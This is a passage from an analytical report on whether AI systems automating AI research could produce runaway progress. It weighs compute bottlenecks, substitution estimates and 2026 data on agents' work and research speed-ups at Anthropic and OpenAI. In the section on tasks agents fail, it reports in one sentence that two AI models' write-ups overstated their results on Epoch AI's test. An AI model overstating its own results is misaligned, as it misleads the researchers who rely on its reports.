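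The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate that final training runs took 10 percent of OpenAI's research and training compute that year implies that research compute was nine times training compute. An error in the ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption also means that every company runs the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Training compute then appears on both sides of the equation, and the regression is really explaining headcount. Its nearly perfect fit (an R² of 0.98) is therefore not very reassuring.

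The higher estimate is also uncertain. It drops to 1.49, with a standard error of about 0.7, if the data start in 2020. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers complements. The headcounts include people in operations and sales, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Companies also learned during these years that larger models worked better, so they would probably have bought more compute per employee even at constant prices. The regression attributes that increase to cheaper compute and therefore overestimates σ.

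Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### The dispute over a compute bottleneck

Researchers at Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, so they used the σ of 0.7 for American manufacturing. In a passage that Forethought quotes, they argued that a σ this low would stop a software-driven acceleration before it made algorithms even ten times more efficient.

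Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note, took this to mean that progress could never be more than about six times faster than today. That ceiling assumes equal weights for compute and labor. A company that minimizes its costs spends on each input in proportion to the input's current effect on output, so spending gives a better idea of the weights. Epoch AI has published breakdowns for three companies:

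| | Research compute ($ million) | Staff ($ million) | Staff as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 4,100 | up to 2,900 | up to 41% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | 142 | 48 | 25% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | 183 | 72 | 28% |

The Anthropic staff figure includes other costs, and all three figures include staff who do no research. If compute has between 59 and 75 percent of the weight, the ceiling at a σ of about 0.7 is only 2 to 4 times today's pace. If the manufacturing figure applies to AI, Epoch AI's argument is therefore stronger than Davidson's reconstruction of it.

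Davidson doubts that it does. He points out that a washing machine factory has nothing like a small-scale experiment. He also considers a ceiling below ten implausible, after discussing with AI researchers what they could do with unlimited help. That judgment depends on the researchers' intuitions, so his more specific replies matter more.

He argues that researchers need experiments, and that better algorithms let them run each experiment with less computing power. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. This is a good reply if researchers can learn what they need from models of that ability. But if the company also uses the new algorithms in its largest training run, its best model improves, and it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken the reply further, since they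 imply that the computing power needed for small experiments has fallen much more slowly than that needed for large ones.

Researchers may also be able to extrapolate from small experiments, though this has had mixed results. Kaplan and his colleagues extrapolated from small models and got the balance between model size and data wrong. Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of the models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and a training setting that should have varied with model size. More careful analysis could probably have caught the last two without larger experiments, and so replaced some of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the mistake would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale, which is a substantial but manageable loss. The Transformer's advantage was already visible in very small models. However, Gundlach and colleagues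 warn that some algorithms might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale, and a company that ran only small experiments would reject them.

Davidson replies to the near-frontier argument that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed sharply as the number the world can run fell, but its measured rate held steady. The number fell because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips. At the rates in the first table, it would fall about twentyfold in a decade.

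This is good evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers also grew and could have made up for part of the loss. The evidence also depends on the measured rate of progress. If much of the progress after 2017 came from training larger Transformers, researchers could have been finding new improvements more slowly without this appearing in the figures.

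A company with abundant AI researchers but too few near-frontier experiments could design algorithms for training runs a hundredth the size of frontier runs. It could then run a hundred times as many experiments at close to the target size. It would give up a hundredfold in training compute, equivalent to about four years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate. If the extra experiments made progress ten times faster, the company would recover the loss in about five months. This works less well if the best algorithms give their full benefit only in larger runs.

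Davidson also expects research to reorganize around whichever input is abundant, and the history of AI supports him up to a point. Researchers found ways to use thousands of times more compute each, and compute's share of spending rose, although a low σ would normally have made it fall. But they had a decade to adapt. AI systems could rewrite research software in days, but they would also have to test which new ways of working were better, and those tests could require the scarce compute. Davidson notes that in principle an unlimited number of AI researchers could replace experiments by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. He concedes that this is not feasible in practice, and the AI researchers would need chips to run anyway.

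His last objection is that estimates of σ describe the effect of more workers, while AI researchers could also be smarter and faster. In a survey he cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Better judgment could raise the ceiling, because choosing experiments that each teach researchers twice as much has the same effect as doubling their compute. Greater speed doesn't raise the ceiling, since it leaves researchers with less compute for each hour of thought. The objection is therefore much stronger for smarter researchers than for faster ones.

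Davidson accepts that compute could become a bottleneck, but he thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would limit progress only after cognitive labor had grown many thousandfold. He estimated a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

### A slow, an ordinary and an automated company

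Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, approach the question without estimating σ. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and the main author, imagines three companies that have the same total compute but very different amounts of labor:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
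| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | nobody above today's median | like a leading AI company's | all about as good as the best |
| Compute (years of one Nvidia H100 chip) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp stands for a company whose researchers are AIs that think 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt gives SlowCorp a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and AutomatedCorp 50 times NormalCorp's staff. He makes the increase larger than the cut to allow for the difficulty of dividing research among many people. He guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. If losing that much labor makes research ten times slower, he argues, gaining a similar amount should make it about ten times faster. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp's research would go 20 times faster than NormalCorp's.

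One objection is that a company hires until another dollar spent on staff is worth about as much as another dollar spent on compute. From that balance, cutting an input can hurt output much more than increasing it helps. Greenblatt gives the example of a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of the water but gain little from a hundred times as much.

The CES function shows how large this asymmetry could be. With equal weights, if cutting labor by some factor makes research ten times slower, raising labor by the same factor makes it ten times faster if σ is 1, but only 4.8 times faster if σ is 0.83 and 3.2 times faster if σ is 0.71. Somebody can therefore agree with Greenblatt about SlowCorp and still expect a modest gain from AutomatedCorp. His comparison gives a tenfold speed-up only if σ is close to 1, and whether it is remains disputed.

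Greenblatt replies that there is nothing special about the present mix of compute and labor. He says that compute for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, and that researchers made good use of it at every stage. He adds that companies cannot buy much faster or much better researchers at any price, so they have not balanced researchers' speed and ability against compute. He also imagines aliens who are naturally as slow as SlowCorp's staff. They would see a company like NormalCorp as their automated future, and they would be wrong to assume that they were already close to the limit.

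The growth of compute relative to research staff is strong evidence against the idea that AI research needs a fixed ratio of compute to researchers. But it does not rule out a bottleneck in near-frontier experiments, because the number of those experiments did not rise with compute. The alien example shows that people should not assume they are near a limit, but it does not show that they are far from one.

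SlowCorp also seems slow partly because today's research methods were not designed for its conditions. To use its compute in a week, it would need about 500 million chips, or more than 600,000 per employee, and today's methods could not keep them busy. Companies that had always worked under those conditions would have automated far more of their experiments and designed training runs that finish in a day, so they would be less handicapped than an ordinary company that suddenly lost its staff. AutomatedCorp might likewise gain little in the first weeks and much more once its researchers had developed methods suited to plentiful research labor and scarce chips.

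### Chinese developers with fewer chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers have stayed fairly close to the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had the highest score of any model with openly published weights on an index of cyberattack and defense skills in October 2026. It scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

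Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute do not yet cover Chinese companies, but spending figures give some idea of the gap. If Z.ai spent as much in the second half of 2025 as in the first, its research compute for the year cost about $366 million, an eleventh of Anthropic's. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and at that rate it takes about 21 months to grow elevenfold. Z.ai lagged by less than a third of that time on the index. The comparison is loose because the spending is from the year before the model and the index covers only one kind of skill. A dollar may also buy a different amount of compute in China.

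Following is much easier than leading, so a developer that catches up with fewer chips has not necessarily made up for them with clever research. It can read the leaders' published research, see which products worked, and skip the experiments that failed. It can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and so acquire abilities that took another company a great deal of compute to develop. These methods would not help the leading company. Their effect is hard to separate from that of good research because developers rarely disclose how much of their training data came from other companies' models.

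Z.ai was short of chips, but it also spent far less on staff than Anthropic did, at $72 million in the first half of 2025. Staff made up 28 percent of its combined spending on staff and research compute, close to MiniMax's 25 percent, while Anthropic's share was at most 41 percent. Because Chinese salaries are lower, the money paid for more people than it would have in California. Even so, Z.ai looks more like a smaller company with fewer resources overall than one that had replaced compute with researchers.

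## AI research as AI systems take over the researchers' work

In 2026, AI research began to develop the imbalance Patel had asked about. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took over most of the coding at the leading companies and some of the other research work. Compute kept growing, but much more slowly than the use of agents.

### How much labor the companies have added

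Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its products and research tools. A securities filing put the share for September at over 90 percent, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also estimated how much of the company's research Claude leads. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) and its November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, give comparable figures for OpenAI.

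| Measure | Earlier in 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: code written by Claude | over 80% (May) | over 90% (September) |
| Anthropic: AI research and development led by Claude | under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| OpenAI: the median researcher's daily use of AI, at list prices | over $600 (August) | $2,400 (reported in November) |
| OpenAI: two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finish unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |

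A researcher who uses $2,400 worth of AI a day uses about $600,000 worth in a working year. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also said in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

The estimate that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development comes from ratings that Claude itself produced. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, chat messages and documents for July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then studied how the staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over. Claude "leads" if it can do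 most of the work from a general instruction while people only supervise. By August it at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. The share that Claude led rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months, which is too large a rise to dismiss even if the ratings are generous.

Lines of code overstate the increase in labor. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing put the figure for the third quarter at over 45 times. Such a large jump in one quarter suggests that the two figures count different things. A discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, gives the example of an engineer who spends half the day coding and half on other work, with every project needing the two in fixed proportion. If coding becomes instantaneous, the engineer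 can finish twice as many projects, and so writes only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore implies that engineers use code for things they used to do without it, or that much of the new code is worth less. People also have to review the code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this became the constraint.

OpenAI's count of working time is closer to a measure of labor. Until June 2026, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday its staff worked. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the company's research labor would have roughly quadrupled. But an agent's day could be worth much more than a person's on a routine task, and nothing on a task the agent fails.

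### Tasks the agents still fail

Agents' success varies greatly with the type of task. According to OpenAI's November figures, they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. In the September data, a researcher had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

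Agents have eased some smaller bottlenecks. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at fixing problems with the company's research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its sessions so it could work on other improvements.

Inventing a new method is much harder for AI systems. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Two models tried to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5, which had found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July, achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew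 of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether models can invent such a method.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers behind the unpublished work rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the failure fits Epoch AI's finding that agents are much better at carrying out experiments than at interpreting them.

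Anthropic's evidence on research judgment is more favorable. The company took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared the next step Claude proposed with the one a researcher had chosen. Claude's proposal was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web. However, a next step is a small decision, and a researcher can make many good ones while pursuing an idea that could never work.

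### How much faster progress has become

METR measures AI progress with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

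METR first estimated a doubling every seven months for models since 2019, so the pace appears to have nearly doubled. But most of the change came before agents were doing much research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a later METR estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023, and the new pace is only about 1.2 times as fast as that. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the models released in 2024 and 2025, had already put the doubling time at 3.5 months, and compared with that estimate the pace has not increased further.

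Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. This new way of using compute therefore explains the acceleration better than AI labor does.

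The best evidence of a more recent speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the company is progressing about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use. They used Anthropic's version of the capabilities index to compare the period since October 2025 with the 19 months before it. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

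The baseline for this comparison begins just before the acceleration of April 2024, so a doubling since then is in addition to that acceleration. But METR's result depends on how the data are analyzed, and reasonable alternatives gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

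*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in Anthropic's progress. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Readers cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

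Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that report gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low.

All of these measures capture progress on tasks with clear answers better than progress on the messier work that research involves. A public model has a horizon of up to 27 hours, yet OpenAI reports that its agents finish fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them. These results probably differ because METR's tasks come with precise instructions and answers that a program can check. METR (2026) pointed out in July that benchmarks of AI research often do not resemble work at the frontier,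 and that agents may solve textbook problems well without being able to improve a highly optimized algorithm.

### What ten times the labor would reveal

If a company has ten times its former research labor but the same compute, the CES function with equal weights predicts speed-ups of 3.2, 2.8 and 2.4 times at σ values of 1, 0.83 and 0.71. These predictions differ by at most a third, while the upper end of METR's confidence interval is nearly twice the lower end. With a million times the labor, the same values of σ give speed-ups of 1,000, 24 and 5.6 times. The companies' measurements so far are therefore consistent with both an explosion and a ceiling.

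If an agent's workday equaled a person's, OpenAI's count of agent workdays would imply a fourfold increase, for which the predictions are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.8. All three are close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. The agreement is probably partly luck, since the figures come from different companies and nobody knows how an agent's workday compares with a person's.

Uncertainty about the weights of compute and labor makes σ even harder to estimate. If a tenfold increase in labor doubles the speed of research, σ is 1 with a compute weight of 70 percent and 0.71 with a weight of 60 percent. Spending by AI companies is consistent with either weight. With a million times the labor, research would go 63 times as fast in the first case and less than 4 times as fast in the second.

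Real companies also do not hold compute fixed. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Their use of agents rose too, but OpenAI notes that its available compute grew significantly over the same period, so it is impossible to tell how many of the extra experiments resulted from using agents.

An event at OpenAI in August 2026 gave some indication of how scarce chips are. The company restricted work on a new model, Astra, after early signs that it might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Within a week, it had cut the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59 percent. Work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if compute were a bottleneck. But any company would try to keep such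 expensive chips busy, and nobody reported how useful the replacement experiments were.

AI labor itself requires compute, so a company with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more of the experiments they propose. The calculations above leave out this tradeoff, so they overstate what a company could gain by adding agents without buying chips.

### When acceleration would sustain itself

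Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI would keep speeding up its own development even if human labor and compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. As in Davidson's example of the AI workers who write papers, each round of improvement has to add enough research effort to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Their condition is

r × c × u > 1

Here r is the returns to research, the same ratio as for computer chips. It is the number of times algorithms double in efficiency each time research effort doubles. The second factor, c, is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index from better algorithms, and u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point.

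They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. From the relationship between training compute and index scores, they estimate c at 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 only if u is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. In other words, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and a 15 percent gain for each point roughly doubles research effort. With r at 1, that is just enough to find the next doubling in the same time as the last. (The scale is not far from everyday experience: Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7.)

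To estimate u, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies of AI's effect on engineers at the earlier date had found no clear benefit. A 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff put their productivity gain from a recent Claude model at about fourfold. Over 16 points, that is 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by only about half, and the acceleration dies out. Staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive to reach the threshold.

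The fourfold gain is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much time AI saves them, and a whole research program gains less than an individual engineer because it also has to wait for experiments. If the true gain is twofold, the gain per point is only about 4 percent. That figure is an average, and the gain per point has probably risen with newer models. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since GPT-2 could barely write a paragraph and could not debug a training run.

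Another way of estimating u suggests why it should rise. If companies spend efficiently, u equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI workers, multiplied by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Cunningham and colleagues put that factor between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, u would cross the threshold once about half of research spending went on AI workers, but at 0.15 almost all of it would have to. No company has published this share. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in compute for coding agents means that the share is growing very quickly, but it could have started from almost nothing.

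The 15 percent threshold is as uncertain as the 9 percent figure. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, and research effort still grows threefold, r is about 2.1 and the threshold is about 7 percent, which is below even the historical average. If the new agents make research effort grow fivefold a year while algorithms improve only threefold, the threshold rises to about 23 percent. The condition also assumes that better algorithms raise capability as much as more training compute does. If algorithms deliver their gains mainly in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, c is lower on fixed hardware and the threshold is higher.

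Even a real acceleration may be brief. Suppose that training a model requires two processes, each of which uses half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that process's compute to almost nothing cuts the total by almost half, but further gains require improving the other process. Some parts also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a growth spurt, and they expect spurts first in the parts of research where success is easy to verify.

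### The share of tasks and the number of workers

In Tadepalli's model, AI can improve as a researcher either by becoming capable of more kinds of research task or by doing more work per chip on the tasks it already does. Progress in one cannot replace progress in the other. If AI only works faster, the remaining human tasks limit overall progress, like the weak links in Jones and Tonetti's model of the economy. The number of AI workers never grows if AI only learns new tasks, because the same chips have to cover more work. A self-sustaining acceleration requires returns above 1 on both kinds of improvement.

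Tadepalli estimates the returns on capability from METR's time horizons. If longer tasks become rarer at the same rate as in METR's collection, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that people still do. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in horizons to better algorithms and the rest to more compute. He estimates returns of 3.45 on capability and 1.07 on efficiency. When he varied all the inputs within ranges consistent with published studies, both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations.

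He warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. The figure is also limited because the model covers only the compute that runs AI workers. It leaves out the compute for experiments and training runs, so it cannot be used to test for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu looked for. Better data would help most on the growth of efficiency, which alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result because existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

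Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden expect faster progress in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), which assumes that AI can already do all AI research. They think it about 60 percent likely that better software would then produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20 percent likely that it would produce more than ten. Their central estimate for r is 1.2, according to Tadepalli, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6 based on computer vision.

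An r of 1.2 is only slightly above the break-even point, and by itself it makes progress accelerate slowly at first. If no research is lost to people or agents duplicating each other's work, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the next one takes 11 percent less time. Efficiency that triples every year doubles about every seven and a half months. If doublings start at that pace and each takes 11 percent less time than the last, the formula gives infinite progress after between five and six years. In practice, progress would reach some physical limit instead.

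The forecast depends on σ as well as r, because σ sets the size of the initial jump in research speed when AI first replaces the human staff. If the jump makes research ten times as fast, the same process takes about seven months. If a shortage of experiments limits the jump to 2.4 times, the process takes over two years, even assuming the shortage gets no worse afterwards.

In a survey that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a 20 percent chance that the growth of effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and professional forecasters gave an 8 percent chance. These forecasts are more cautious than Davidson and Houlden's but do not directly contradict them, because the respondents were not assuming full automation. The survey also predates nearly all of the growth in agents' work.

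### How many researchers can work at once

Most of these models assume that there is always useful work for another researcher. Trammell (2026) disputes this in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Doubling the workers and machines can double the output of goods by duplicating the existing process, but repeating a discovery adds no value. Extra researchers help only if somebody can divide the work into different tasks, have them done at the same time, and combine the results.

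He gives the example of engineers trying to make a robot factory produce its robots more cheaply. With today's tools, no number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over, and most of these steps must wait for the previous one. A good enough simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone has to build it first.

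AI research also has steps that must happen in order. A training run consists of calculations that depend on earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs but do not make each run much shorter. A million AI researchers would also need to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Trammell calls whatever makes this possible "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's software for teams of agents, which lets a project make good use of more compute. In his model, effective research effort equals the research inputs available or the amount that current methods can use, whichever is smaller.

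The CES function does not limit how much labor research methods can employ. At a σ of 1, a million times the labor makes research a thousand times as fast, but if current methods can employ only a thousand times the labor, research is only about 32 times as fast. Abundant compute would remove a shortage of experiments, but not this limit.

What happens next depends on how quickly the methods improve, and Trammell distinguishes three cases. The example with an r of 1.2 can illustrate them. In that example, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.78 times as much research as the last and doubles the number of AI researchers.

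| How many times more researchers can work usefully after each doubling | Time for the next doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 11% shorter | explosion, as in the usual models |
| 1.9 | 6% shorter | slower explosion |
| 1.78 | the same | steady growth, possibly faster than today's |

If the number rose by less than 1.78 times, growth would slow down. Small differences in how well agents cooperate could therefore decide whether progress explodes, and nobody has measured these differences. Trammell thinks that methods of dividing up research have historically kept pace with the number of researchers, so a shortage of people usually limited research more than a shortage of such methods did. He does not think we can tell from that history what happens when the number of researchers multiplies within months.

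AI systems have some advantages as colleagues. New copies start with the same knowledge, so they do not need years of training, and they can share code and complete records of their experiments. Trammell expects these advantages to bring a large one-time gain. But copies of one model also share its blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Today's AI teams think much less diversely than human teams, though developers may eventually be able to train AI teams that think more diversely.

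He proposes giving ever larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, such as training a small language model, NanoGPT, with less compute. The results would show how large a group can get before additional agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit. Because the time is short and the problem is fixed, the experiment could separate the difficulty of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which the chip industry's record could not do. A company could also estimate σ from the same experiment by varying the compute available to each group.
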